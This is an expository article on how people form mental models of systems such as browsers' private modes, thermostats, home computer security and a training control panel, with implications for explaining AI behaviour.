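# Users' Mental Models of Computer Systems and the Explanation of AI Behaviour

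## What a mental model is and how people form one

A mental model is the internal account of a system that a person uses to explain it, predict it and decide how to act on it. Psychologists first used the idea to describe thinking in general. In the early 1980s, researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers) applied it to people using calculators and text editors, and researchers now apply it to users of driver-assistance systems, recommenders and chatbots. Prediction matters in practice because someone who can predict a machine knows roughly when to rely on it and when to step in. Poor predictions can lead to mistakes that the person doesn't notice.

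Private browsing is an everyday example. All the major web browsers offer a mode, called Incognito in Google's Chrome, that keeps no browsing history or cookies once the user closes the window. Wu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Your Secrets Are Safe*, asked 460 people in the United States what would happen to an imaginary user in twenty browsing situations. More than half (56.3%) mistakenly thought that Google would not save the user's searches in private mode, even while the user was logged in to a Google account. Similarly, 37.0% mistakenly thought that an employer could not track private browsing on the employer's own network. Even Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has talked this way. Wu and colleagues quote him recommending incognito mode to anyone who did not want federal and state authorities to track them.

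Wu and colleagues had each participant read one of 13 explanations of private browsing before answering questions about it. Twelve came from the start pages of real browsers' private modes, and the researchers wrote the other as a deliberately vague control. On the 14 situations where the right answer was the same for every browser, readers of the vague text got 10.4 right on average, while readers of Chrome's current and previous desktop texts got 11.1 and 11.3. No other text, including Chrome's mobile one, did significantly better than the control, though with about 35 readers per text the study could easily have missed a small improvement. Readers of Firefox's desktop text were significantly more confident than the control group, but their gain in correct answers fell just short of significance.

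A start page like this is a simple explanation interface, the part of a system that gives users an account of how the system works or why it produced a particular output. In an AI system, this interface might be a list of the factors behind a credit score, a line of text under a recommended song, or a chatbot's commentary on its own answer.

A class action filed in June 2020 accused Google of tracking Chrome users who had switched to Incognito (Fortune, 2024). Under the settlement terms of April 2024, Google agreed to delete billions of records and to state on the Incognito start page that it collects data from third-party sites regardless of browsing mode (Schneier, 2024, *Class-Action Lawsuit against Google's Incognito Mode*).

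### A model that a person can run

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, proposed that people think by modelling the world. A person translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an expectation about what will happen. Craik used "model" to mean something with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, though it need not look like that process. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it gave the height of the water because it combined oscillations in the way the tide does. A creature with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out several actions and pick the best one without carrying each of them out, just as a bridge design can be tested without building the bridge and sending a train over it.

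Two books called *Mental Models* came out in 1983. In one, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people understand language and draw inferences by building models of the situations they hear or read about, rather than by applying rules of logic. Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited the other, a less general collection. Anderson, Howe and Tolmie point to its chapters on particular subjects such as heat, electricity and falling objects. Research on mental models of computers grew mostly out of one chapter in that collection, by the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. Schulz remarks that papers on mental models in computer science and HCI almost always cite this chapter.

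Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, asked researchers to keep four things apart:

- the target system, *t*, which is the machine or program itself;
- the conceptual model of it, *C(t)*, an accurate, consistent and complete account that designers, teachers or scientists devise;
- the user's mental model, *M(t)*, which is whatever the person actually has in their head;
- the researcher's description of that mental model, *C(M(t))*, a model of a model.

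In the browsing case, *t* is the browser. *C(t)* includes the fact that private mode deletes only the browser's own records. One user's *M(t)* might be "nobody can see what I do in this window", and *C(M(t))* is how Wu and colleagues described that model after reading the user's answers. The last item matters because a researcher can understand the system perfectly and still misdescribe what the user believes about it.

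Norman argued that people use mental models to predict what a system will do, so they must be able to "run" a model by imagining an action and working out how the system would respond. Carroll and Olson (1987) based their definition on the same ability in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report for the US National Research Council. They defined a user with a mental model as someone who knows enough about a system to try out actions mentally before choosing one.

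Real users manage this only in part. Norman watched people solve arithmetic problems on three kinds of handheld calculator, asked them to think aloud, and questioned them afterwards. All were reasonably experienced with the machines, yet they all pressed CLEAR several times before each new problem, although two of the three kinds did not need clearing. One explained that "sometimes it doesn't register". In the middle of a problem, the same people hesitated to press CLEAR for fear of wiping too much. Norman concluded from this and similar observations that users' models are incomplete and unstable, since people forget details they have not used for a while. He also concluded that people confuse similar devices and have a severely limited ability to run a model in their heads.

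Norman thought the extra presses made sense. The simplest calculator needed two presses to clear everything, and pressing extra times works on every calculator, so people don't have to remember how many presses each one needs. People will do extra physical work to avoid mental work. They may also doubt what they know even when it is correct, so a description of someone's model has to include how sure they are of each part.

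### What the machine shows

Designers cannot give users their conceptual model directly. In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) introduced the term "system image" for everything the user encounters, including the knobs, display, error messages and manual. Users build their own model only by interpreting this system image. Many people never open the manual, so designers must convey their model mostly through the device itself.

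Norman's own refrigerator encouraged a wrong mental model. Its two controls were labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", which suggested that each set the temperature of one compartment, but changing either control affected both compartments. Norman suspected that there was only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat, and that one control set the thermostat while the other divided the cold air between the compartments. A plate inside listed recommended settings and an instruction to wait 24 hours for the temperature to stabilise, by which time the owner had probably forgotten what they changed. Two sentences explaining the thermostat and the division of air would have made the controls usable.

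Norman cited the spreadsheet as a success because it matched the way accountants and budget planners already thought about their work. Norman was much less hopeful about general-purpose systems with an unlimited range of users, and wrote that designing one coherent conceptual model for them was "perhaps undoable". Large language models (LLMs) present the same difficulty. An LLM is trained to continue text, and is the basis of current chatbots, writing assistants and agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on files, programs or websites). One LLM can draft a letter, debug a program and discuss a medical symptom through the same empty text box, so the box gives users very little from which to build a mental model.

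The system image also helps explain the errors people made about private browsing. Only 5.2% of the participants in Wu and colleagues' study were wrong about whether the history menu would list pages visited in private mode, and only 2.8% about whether downloaded files would stay on the computer, both of which users can see. Errors about an employer's network log or Google's servers, which no part of the browser shows, were many times more common. The system image doesn't explain every error, since about half the participants were also wrong about whether the browser's list of downloads survives, which anyone can check in a few seconds.

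### Analogy, instruction, trial and error, other people

People who have seen little of a new system understand it by analogy with one they already know. Early users of word processors, for example, thought of them as typewriters. Carroll and Olson describe how these users quickly learned the keys that worked the same way on both machines, such as the letter keys, but kept making mistakes with the backspace and carriage-return keys, which worked differently on a screen. Craik had earlier written that any working model is in a sense an analogy and is bound to break down somewhere. Users can learn about the new system when an analogy breaks down. One learner at an early desktop interface tried to tear a sheet off a picture of a paper pad by sweeping the cursor across it, and when this failed, the learner found out something specific about how icons work.

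Teachers can supply the analogy. David Rumelhart and Norman taught a text editor by comparing it to a secretary, a card file and a tape recorder, each of which explained a different feature. Their students did well overall, but sometimes reasoned from one comparison when they needed another.

People who learn by trial and error depend on the feedback the system gives them. Carroll and Olson mention a student who decided that the plus and equals keys on a calculator did nothing, because pressing them did not visibly change the display. The student reasoned soundly, but from poor evidence. Long practice does not necessarily correct such beliefs. When Richard Mayer and Piraye Bayman asked experienced calculator users to predict the result of a series of key presses, some expected the machine to calculate after each number, some after each operation key and some only at the equals sign. Private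 browsing looks similar. Wu and colleagues found no relation between the share of browsing that participants did in private mode and the number of situations they judged correctly, and those who used it more were less confident.

People also form mental models by learning from others. Carroll and Olson list imitation alongside experience and training, and cite Clayton Lewis's work on how an observer builds a set of rules by linking another person's actions to their probable causes. People pass on explanations in conversation too, and researchers call an explanation a folk theory when a group shares it and learned it from daily life rather than from specialists.

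### Knowing what it does and knowing how it works

A functional model is knowledge of what a system does and how to use it, while a structural model is knowledge of its internal parts and how they produce that behaviour.

Suppose an employee looks for another job during the lunch break. They open a private window on a laptop connected to the office network, log in to their Google account and search. Their functional model is one rule: after they close the window, the search is not in the history. The rule is true, and it is enough for the situation private mode was made for, in which a colleague later borrows the laptop.

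An employee with a structural model knows that a search leaves traces in several places. The browser keeps a record on the laptop, and the request travels across the employer's network and through an internet provider to Google, which can attach it to the employee's account. Closing the private window deletes only the browser's record. From this the employee can work out cases for which they never learned a rule. The colleague will find nothing, but the employer can still track the browsing and Google can still store the search under the employee's name. Using a home network would keep the search off the employer's network, but it would still reach Google. Logging out of the account, or never logging in, would keep Google from storing the search under the employee's name.

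The most common errors in Wu and colleagues' study come from applying the functional rule where the structural facts don't support it. According to UChicago News, the central confusion was mistaking protection on the local device for protection from websites and service providers. Miranda Wei, one of the researchers, suggested in the same article that private mode made more sense when people shared computers.

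Not everyone necessarily needs to know how a system works inside. *Mental models*, a set of teaching notes from the University of California, Irvine, recommends functional models for everyday use and structural models for breakdowns. It adds that people can hardly acquire a structural model from use alone. If that is right, anyone who wants users to have a structural model must find a way to explain it.

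### Getting the model out of someone's head

Elicitation is any method of getting a person's mental model into a form others can examine. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a proposal for a 2027 research workshop, sorts the methods into four families: questions asked by a researcher, talk led by the participant, structured judgments such as prediction tests, and objects the participant makes or arranges.

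*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, gives structured interviews as the typical method for studying mental models, sometimes combined with questions about what people are thinking while they do another task. The interviewers in *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (2018) asked participants to explain what opening a private window meant, and then which parties, if any, could learn what they did there, and how. Such questions draw out reasons that a multiple-choice question would miss, but they can also lead people to form reasons they didn't have before. A person who has never wondered whether their employer can see a private window will usually produce an answer when asked, and in the transcript that answer looks just like a settled belief.

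When people think aloud, as Norman's calculator users did, they describe their actions as they perform them, but they say little about steps that have become automatic with practice. In a teach-back, participants explain the system as if to a learner, and may leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, which can include their mistaken assumptions.

In a prediction test, the researcher describes a situation and the participant predicts the outcome without having to state a theory. Hundreds of people can take the same test, but the score doesn't show their reasoning. Among participants in Wu and colleagues' study who thought Google would not save a logged-in user's searches, 144 confused the browser's history with Google's, while 77 believed that private mode would remove the logged information afterwards. Both models led to the same wrong answer, but a designer would need different words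 to correct each one. Wu and colleagues could tell them apart only because they had also asked for written reasons. A right answer can be just as uninformative if it comes from a memorised rule. If the researcher only asks people to rate their own understanding, the result measures how well they feel they understand.

Drawings and card-sorting tasks show which parts a person thinks a system has and which ones they think belong together. They are worse at showing what the person thinks happens first, or what would happen under a given condition, such as the user logging out. In a sorting task, the researcher has also often chosen the parts in advance.

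Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, treated the choice of method for eliciting mental models as a key problem for AI research, since people mostly form their model of an AI system from their own experience with it. The field had still not settled on an answer by 2026, when *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 empirical studies that elicited people's mental models of AI systems. Some evaluated people's understanding of one particular system, and others examined what people believe about a whole class of systems. The choice of method depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on any theory of what a mental model is, especially in studies of predictive and explainable AI and of self-driving or driver-assistance vehicles.

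The reviewers also found that functional and structural models no longer covered everything researchers were looking for. Some researchers framed understanding as analogy, asking what familiar thing the system resembles. Others used human-like framings, asking about an AI system in terms one would use for a person. Analogy is not new, as the typewriter comparison shows. Human-like framings carry a particular risk, because asking what a chatbot "wants" may give participants the idea that the researcher hopes to detect. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy offer nine guidelines for choosing a method more deliberately.

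### Is the term too loose to be useful?

Some researchers doubt that "mental model" refers to any one thing. *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research* (Doyle and Ford, 1997) quotes the systems theorist Jay Forrester, who used the term for a person's image of a city, a government or a country. *On Looking into the Black Box* (Rouse and Morris, 1985), which is about human-machine systems, includes knowledge of a system's purpose and form in the term, but Carroll and Olson leave this out. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues complain that people in current AI research use the term interchangeably with "folk theory" and "sensemaking", and that each elicitation method assumes something different about what it is measuring. This makes it hard to tell whether findings based on drawings agree with findings based on test scores.

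Carroll and Olson questioned whether there was much evidence that people have mental models at all. Most of the evidence came from people's own reports, which might be rationalisations. Many users get by on memorised sequences. At the University of Michigan, for example, people printed files by typing long strings of commands that meant almost nothing to them. As long as nothing changes, someone who has memorised such a string behaves the same as someone who understands the printer.

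The best reply is to run an experiment, as Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran did in 1982 in a study that Carroll and Olson describe. They taught one group of students to use a calculator through step-by-step procedures, and another group through an account of its internal registers and stack. The two groups performed identically on standard problems, but the second group did better on novel ones. A memorised procedure does not help with a problem it was not made for, so the difference is hard to explain unless the second group was reasoning from a model. Matched tasks of this kind, together with prediction tests, allow different laboratories to use the term "mental model" in the same way, to mean whatever lets a person get unfamiliar cases right.

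This reply works better for some purposes than for others. Halasz and Moran knew what model their students had because they had taught it, whereas most users form their own. Teaching a model does not always help people with new problems either. Mark Schlager and William Ogden taught students to query a database, some with a model and some with a method, and both groups learned faster on the types of query their lessons covered and had difficulty with the others. A test result therefore applies to particular people, a particular system and particular cases, and it would be unwise to base a general theory of the user's mind on it. It may still be enough for someone designing an explanation. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, which are files that the version-control program Git should ignore.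 The agent may well read them, and the programmer may then unknowingly send sensitive data to another company. Researchers can find out who holds this belief by asking one question, even if they disagree about what to call it.

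## Thermostats and computer viruses: wrong theories that guide action

A traditional home thermostat has a single dial or lever, and hardly anyone is taught how it works. People still adjust it, typically more than once a day, so they must have some idea of what the dial does. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, called such an idea a folk theory because people share it and learn it from daily life. Kempton chose the word "theory" because the idea uses abstractions that apply to many similar situations, which lets people make predictions and decide what to do.

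Kempton had three sets of data. The first was exploratory interviews with 30 Michigan households about managing energy, which often contained little about thermostats. The second was eight longer interviews with 12 people, also in Michigan, about comfort and thermostat control. The third came from New Jersey, where automatic devices had recorded the thermostat settings in 26 identical townhouses every hour for two years. Nobody had interviewed the townhouse residents about their theories, which limits what we can conclude from the recordings.

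### One cold room, two theories

Kempton inferred two folk theories from the interviews. According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it near the setting. According to the valve theory, the dial controls how much heat the furnace gives out, the way a tap controls the flow of water.

Suppose someone comes home on a winter evening to a living room at 58°F (14°C) and wants it at 68°F (20°C). If they hold the feedback theory, they think the furnace has only one speed. Setting the dial to 68°F turns the furnace on until the room reaches that temperature. Setting it to 85°F would not get the room to 68°F any sooner, because the furnace would produce heat at the same rate and run for longer. So they turn the dial to 68°F and leave it there.

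Someone with the valve theory expects a setting of 85°F to produce more heat per minute than a setting of 68°F. They turn the dial up high, wait for the room to warm, and then try to find a middle setting at which the heat coming in matches the heat leaking out. If the night gets colder, the room will lose heat faster, so they expect to turn the dial up again.

A well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, gave the clearest account of the valve theory. Bill compared the thermostat to the gas pedal of a car, and when Kempton asked for similar devices he named electric mixers and taps. He put light switches in a different class because they are only on or off. Early in the interview Bill had called himself "ignorant" about thermostats because he couldn't remember the official explanation, but he then gave a detailed one of his own.

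Bill did not always follow his theory. He felt it was a little sinful to turn the heat up high, so he sometimes set the dial to the temperature he eventually wanted and put up with the cold. An observer who saw only the dial would have concluded that he held the feedback theory.

### What the recordings can show

Kempton compared two of the 26 townhouses. In one, the thermostat setting changed at about the times when people get up, go out, eat or go to bed, and sometimes stayed the same for days. In the other, someone changed the setting at least once an hour whenever anybody was likely to be awake, and it ranged from 61°F to 85°F over the two years. Kempton suggested that the first household held the feedback theory and the second the valve theory.

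This is a guess from behaviour, and Kempton acknowledged that a family disagreement about the right temperature could also produce frequent changes. In *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, Kempton partly addressed this uncertainty with seven Michigan houses where researchers both interviewed the occupants and recorded the thermostat settings. One couple in their early sixties gave an explanation close to an engineer's, and their settings followed a regular daily pattern. In another house, a woman named Jonelle lived with her mother, three grandchildren and occasional visitors, and the settings varied between 50°F and 86°F with no daily cycle.

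In her first interview, Jonelle described turning the heat down before work and explained correctly that the furnace comes back on when the house has cooled. Kempton initially expected a regular pattern and a feedback theory. In a second interview, while discussing graphs of her own settings, Jonelle talked about a "high heat" that came out at higher settings and compared it to preheating an oven. She had parts of both theories. Kempton suspected that most people do, but had no formal data to support this.

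A mixture like this may not deserve the word "theory". Kempton mentions Andrea diSessa, who studied how people learn physics and argued that what look like naive theories are loose collections of simple intuitions. Some of Kempton's evidence fits that view. Dedre Gentner and Yvette Tenney had asked 43 college students in Massachusetts how they would heat a cold house as quickly as possible. Between 24% and 46% would have turned the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on which similar situations the researchers had asked about beforehand. At least some students seem to have worked out an answer on the spot, using whatever comparison was fresh in their minds.

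Kempton used that survey and two other sources to estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. In the focused interviews, two of the 12 people gave the theory in full and at least three gave part of it. In a study in Wales, 62% of those interviewed in 38 new houses said that turning the thermostat up full would warm a cold house faster. The estimate is rough because no national survey existed.

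### Why a wrong theory can work well

Technically minded readers told Kempton that the feedback theory was correct and the valve theory was wrong. Kempton agreed that the feedback theory was much closer to the mechanism, which makes it a simple structural model. But he thought a theory for using a thermostat should be judged by how comfortable people are and how much fuel they burn.

By that standard the valve theory does quite well. People who follow it turn the heat up in cold weather, and in many houses they should, because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms chilly even when the air at the thermostat has reached the set temperature. They also set the dial high for a while when they come in from the cold. That makes some sense, because their clothes, the walls and the furniture are still cold when the air reaches the right temperature, so they still feel cold. The theory also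 correctly implies that lower settings use less fuel, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat to the outside.

The feedback theory can mislead people about turning the heat down at night. One woman told Kempton that her husband was sure this saved nothing, because everything in the house would cool to 55°F and reheating it to 65°F would take more fuel than keeping it there. The husband was right that the furnace would have to run for a long time in the morning, but he overlooked that a cooler house loses less heat overnight. The feedback theory does not cover heat loss, so he needed a second theory for that.

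People who hold the valve theory adjust the dial more than they need to, and they waste fuel if they forget to turn it back down. Kempton did not find that waste in Jonelle's house. After a rough correction for the weather, the house used more energy the following year, when a new head of household left the thermostat at a single, slightly higher setting all day.

Kempton probably gives the valve theory too much credit. Someone with the feedback theory who still feels cold at 68°F can set the thermostat to 72°F for an hour without contradicting the theory. Someone with the valve theory might also see no point in turning the heat down at night if they expect to need a bigger flow in the morning. Still, a theory that is wrong about the mechanism can lead to the right decision most of the time, and a more accurate theory can lead to an expensive mistake if it leaves out something important.

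### Later tests of the thermostat theories

In the doctoral thesis *Mental Models*, Kirsten Revell (2015) returned to the subject in Britain, where a typical heating system has a thermostat, a programmer that sets the hours, a button that overrides the programmer, and a valve on each radiator. Revell interviewed six householders in matched university houses in Southampton and drew a diagram of the heating system with each. Most were overseas students or their partners from warm countries, so they had few habits from earlier heating systems but were not typical of British households.

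Four of the six held the feedback theory of the thermostat. One of them regularly turned the dial down to 20°C after her husband had turned it up to 22°C. He studied downstairs while she exercised or slept upstairs. She believed the thermostat measured the temperature of the whole house, but it measured the temperature of the hall. A researcher using Kempton's method could easily have classified this household as believers in the valve theory from the recordings alone.

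A fifth householder thought that each thermostat setting made the boiler heat a fixed volume of water, with more water for higher settings. Her theory resembles the valve theory, but she left the thermostat at 20°C and relied on the heating programmer, much as someone with the feedback theory might.

The sixth did not include a thermostat in her diagram. When she pressed the override button, the heating came on and went off again after about 15 minutes, and she complained that "it doesn't obey me". Revell thinks the thermostat was probably switching the boiler off because the air around it had reached the set temperature. The woman could not have worked this out because her mental model had no thermostat in it. She sometimes used an electric heater instead. Official advice to turn the thermostat down by one degree would have meant little to her.

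Even people who share a theory of the thermostat may heat their homes differently. *When energy saving advice leads to more, rather than less, consumption* (Revell and Stanton, 2015) used interviews and boiler records to compare three households that all held the feedback theory. The households' heating strategies differed because they had different ideas about how the whole heating system fitted together. The feedback theory also left out how warm air moves around a house and how the outside temperature affects heat loss, and these gaps helped explain differences in how long the boilers ran.

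*Revisiting Home Heat Control Theories through a UK Care Home Field Trial* (Aragon et al., 2022) is the largest of these follow-ups but provides the least evidence about what people believed. It analysed a year of settings from 47 flats in a Portsmouth building where "smart" radiator valves had replaced manual ones. Residents of 24.5% of the flats hardly touched the new valves. In 49% they changed the setting now and then, more often in colder weather, which the researchers took as a sign of the feedback theory. In the remaining 26.5% they moved the dial almost daily, often from one extreme to the other.

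Aragon and colleagues thought that last group seemed to be using the new valves like the old ones, which had been either fully open or fully closed, even though staff or researchers had briefed them on how the new ones worked. They preferred this explanation to belief in the valve theory. It is plausible that an old mental model survived the change of equipment, but the researchers did not interview residents about their mental models, and other explanations are possible. Many residents complained that even the top setting of 30°C gave less heat than before, which might lead them to turn the dial all the way up whatever they believed about how it worked. Residents also paid a flat rate for heating, so high settings cost them nothing extra.

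### Folk theories of viruses and hackers

Someone who misunderstands a thermostat usually finds out fairly soon that the room is too hot or too cold. Computer security gives people much less feedback, because an attack may be invisible and a precaution that works produces no visible result. *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) examines how people without security training decide which expert advice to follow. Wash interviewed 33 home computer users and identified eight folk theories, or "folk models". Four were about viruses, a word the interviewees used for almost any malicious software, and four were about hackers.

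The theories of viruses lead to different precautions:

- Some people knew only that viruses are bad. They had heard that they should avoid them, but had no clear idea of what a virus might do to them. Antivirus software sounds like a good thing to such a person, but they have little reason to spend money or effort on it.
- Others thought of a virus as very buggy software, which makes the computer crash or wipes files by accident. Like other software, it gets onto a computer only when somebody puts it there and runs it. It follows that people should be careful about what they download, and that a careful person can do without antivirus software.
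- A third group thought that people write viruses to cause mischief, such as annoying messages or deleted files, and that users catch them from disreputable websites and email attachments. Avoiding those sites and keeping backups both make sense on this theory. Scanning a computer that seems to be running normally does not, since the point of mischief is that the victim notices.
- The last group thought that viruses help criminals by quietly collecting bank details and other personal information. On this theory a computer can be infected and seem perfectly healthy, so it is worth running regular scans and keeping the antivirus software up to date. Backups seem beside the point, because a thief wants to copy the files and has no reason to destroy them.

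The important question about hackers is whom they attack. Some interviewees pictured young, technically skilled show-offs who damage computers to impress their friends, rather like graffiti artists. In this view, any computer could be a target, so everyone needs a firewall (software that blocks unwanted connections) and should keep backups. Others pictured burglars who break into whatever computer they can and look for financial information. This view also gives people reason to use a firewall and good passwords, and to turn the computer off when not using it, but less reason to worry about losing their files.

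The other two theories make advice about securing a home computer look like a waste of time. In one, hackers are criminals who go after "big fish", meaning rich or important people, so ordinary people who believe it think they are too unimportant to attack. In the other, hackers are contractors who steal large databases for criminals. People who believe this may well worry about their bank's computers, but nothing they install at home will protect those.

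Each of these theories has some basis, since pranksters, thieves, targeted attacks and thefts from large databases all exist. Users go wrong when they treat one kind of attack as the whole problem and drop any precaution that does not help against it. Criminals can also change their methods. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, has made it risky to assume that criminals leave files alone.

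Wash was particularly concerned about botnets, which are networks of home computers that attackers have taken over and use to attack somebody else. The owner of one of these computers may lose no files and no money. Owners who expect hackers to cause mischief or steal from them therefore see no sign of a problem, and those who think hackers only pursue rich or important targets never felt at risk. The attacker does not care who the owner is or what is on the disk, because any computer connected to the internet is useful. Wash concluded that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit these gaps in people's theories.

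An article on the research, *Home-computer users at risk due to use of 'folk model' security* (2011), describes two groups of vulnerable users. The first wrongly think they have enough protection, and the second think they have nothing a hacker would want. More reminders to be careful are unlikely to help either group, since the first believe they are already careful and the second don't think the reminders apply to them.

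Interviews can reveal folk theories but not how common they are. For *Too Much Knowledge?* (2015), Wash and Rader surveyed a large representative sample of US internet users about their security beliefs and precautions. Many had only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and these people were the least likely to protect themselves. This fits the interviews, in which people who knew only that viruses were bad had little reason to act. The survey doesn't show that stronger beliefs would make people more careful, because people already interested in security probably have both firmer opinions and better habits. Wash and Rader concluded that different users need different training.

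### Correcting someone who already has a theory

Three people told Kempton that their husband or wife turned up the thermostat to heat the house faster, and that they had repeatedly tried and failed to explain that this didn't work. Kempton thought they failed because they tried to correct one belief when they needed to replace a whole theory. The theory already worked well enough, and their spouse didn't know they had one. To someone who thinks the dial works like a gas pedal, "turning it up won't heat the house faster" sounds about as implausible as "pressing harder won't make the car go faster".

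People can also fit contrary evidence into the theory they have. Bill remembered his parents' furnace switching itself on and off during the night, as the feedback theory predicts, but he decided that his parents must have had a more sophisticated device. Seven months later, Bill told Kempton that the questions had briefly forced the feedback theory on him, but that he had since forgotten it and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. Kempton compares this to the physics students studied by the psychologist Michael McCloskey, who reinterpreted what they learned in class to fit the ideas about motion they already had. Their instructors usually did not know about these ideas.

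Suppose a bank warns its customers that hackers may attack their computers. A customer who pictures hackers as graffiti artists may install a firewall. A customer who pictures them as criminals who target the rich can believe the warning and still do nothing, assuming it is meant for wealthier people. To change that customer's mind, the bank would have to explain that attackers use programs that try every computer they can reach, and that a computer with nothing worth stealing is still useful for attacking others. A customer who thinks viruses arrive only in deliberate downloads would instead need to be told how software can get in without anyone choosing to install it. The bank therefore has to find out what its customers already believe before it writes the warning.

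An explanation may not have to teach users the whole truth. Wash and Rader (2011), in *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, argue that mental models can lead to good security decisions without being technically correct, and propose research into how to shape them without turning everyone into an expert. Kempton similarly worried that converting everyone to the feedback theory would save them some trips to the thermostat but might also remove their reason for turning the heat down at night, a far greater loss.

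A useful wrong theory should not simply be left alone, because it may fail when circumstances change and leave people with nothing to build on. Someone with the feedback theory can add what they learn about heat loss to it, whereas someone with the valve theory has to start again or patch the theory with special rules, as Bill did with his feeling that high settings were sinful. Kempton also reports that people choose the feedback theory on their own when they can see the system operating.

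Revell's thesis tried something like this with a redesigned heating interface, which grouped the controls on one panel and aimed to correct specific misunderstandings found in the interviews. In a simulation, people who used it formed significantly more accurate mental models than people who used typical controls, and they kept the house at their target temperatures for longer. This made the simulated homes more comfortable but did not necessarily save energy.

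## A control panel and a writing assistant: does it help to teach how a system works?

The people Kempton and Wash interviewed had mostly worked out their own theories of thermostats and computer viruses. Researchers can also teach people how a machine works and compare them with people who learned only how to operate it, as Halasz and Moran did with a calculator. Kieras and Bovair (1983) made this comparison with a control panel in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, and Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) made it with an AI writing assistant in *From Use to Oversight*. Such lessons helped people operate the panel but did not help people catch the writing assistant's mistakes, and may have made them worse at it.

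Kieras and Bovair started from two conflicting intuitions. It seems obvious that knowing how a device works should help people operate it, but almost anyone could dial an overseas call without knowing how the telephone network works. Some large manufacturers of word processors had apparently decided to leave explanations of how their products worked out of their training materials. Many customers still learned to use the word processors in a reasonable time, although a lot of their errors seemed to come from not knowing what went on inside.

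### A panel for firing phasers

The panel had a power switch, a selector with three positions, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The goal was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures for doing this, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half of them, the rote group, learned only the procedures. The other half, the diagram group, first learned that the panel fired the phasers (energy weapons) of the starship *Enterprise* in the television series *Star Trek*. They read a description of the system, studied a diagram of it, and had to answer every quiz question correctly before going on. Both groups then had the same training in the procedures, except that the diagram group got a little extra explanation of malfunctions and could see the diagram on the wall until the tests began.

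In the diagram, power flows from the ship to an energy booster, which raises it to the level the phasers need. The booster feeds a main and a secondary accumulator, which store the energy. The selector connects one of the accumulators to the phasers, and each accumulator has its own firing button. The booster and the main accumulator each have a light that comes on only if the component is working and receiving power. The secondary accumulator has no light.

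One of the malfunctions shows how the diagram could help. The operator has instructions to fire from the main accumulator, but that accumulator is broken. When the operator turns on the power, the booster's light comes on but the main accumulator's stays off. The booster must be working, so power is reaching the main accumulator and the fault must be there. The secondary accumulator gets its power directly from the booster and may still work. The operator therefore turns the selector to the secondary accumulator and presses its firing button, and the phaser light flashes.

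Both groups learned a longer procedure for this malfunction. Kieras and Bovair had them try the main accumulator first and switch only after it failed, to see who would notice that the lights made this step unnecessary. An even better shortcut was available when the booster's light stayed off. Nothing could fire without the booster, so the operator could report the fault immediately and shut the system down.

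### Was the lesson worth the time?

The diagram group took an average of 194 seconds to learn each procedure, compared with 270 seconds for the rote group. Over three tests, the last a week later, the diagram group carried out 80% of the procedures correctly and the rote group 67%. Only a quarter of the trials had a shortcut. The diagram group used shortcuts on 10% of all trials, or about 40% of its opportunities, and the rote group on 2%, or 8% of its opportunities. By the third test, the gap in accuracy had narrowed to 78% against 71%, but the diagram group was still much more likely to take shortcuts.

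However, the diagram group had spent an average of 1,141 seconds, or 19 minutes, learning how the system worked. This saved them only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so they finished training more than six minutes behind. If every further procedure had saved them the same average of 76 seconds, they would have needed about 15 procedures in total to make up the time.

That is probably optimistic, because three of the ten procedures account for about four fifths of the time saved. One was the first procedure anyone learned, and the other two were the first in which an accumulator failed and the operator had to switch to the other one. The diagram group was slightly slower on three of the remaining procedures. But they also operated the panel about three seconds faster each time, so they would make up the six minutes after roughly 120 uses. The lesson would be well worth the time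 for someone who operates a panel every day, while someone who uses it twice a year would benefit mainly by making fewer mistakes.

The diagram group did make one mistake more often, which was to press no firing button because they had wrongly concluded that the phasers could not fire. This accounted for 28% of their errors (about 49 cases) and 5% of the rote group's (about 15). Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works can make some parts of performance worse. They also took the different pattern of errors as evidence that *Star Trek* had not simply made the diagram group try harder.

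The diagram group may have inferred too much from a light that was off. When the main accumulator was broken, as in the example above, they got the procedure right 44% of the time a week later, compared with 53% for the rote group. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is striking because the diagram group had originally learned this procedure in less than half the time the rote group took.

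People who had learned a good mental model did not always use it, and both groups did badly when the phasers were broken. With this fault, the lights for the booster and the main accumulator are both on, but pressing the main firing button has no effect. Someone reasoning from the diagram would see that power is reaching the main accumulator, so the fault must be further along and there is no point in trying the secondary one. Yet 80% of the diagram group and 90% of the rote group tried it. They seem to have merged several procedures into one rule of trying the other accumulator whenever the first one fails.

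### Working out the steps

Kieras and Bovair proposed the inference hypothesis, which holds that knowledge of how a device works helps only if it lets the user infer the steps for operating it. If so, the knowledge can be superficial, since a user does not need to know how an accumulator stores energy to choose between two of them. It is also of little use when the steps are obvious or well practised, which is why telephone users can do without it. It should help most when someone is learning an unfamiliar device, dealing with a fault, trying something new or returning after a long break.

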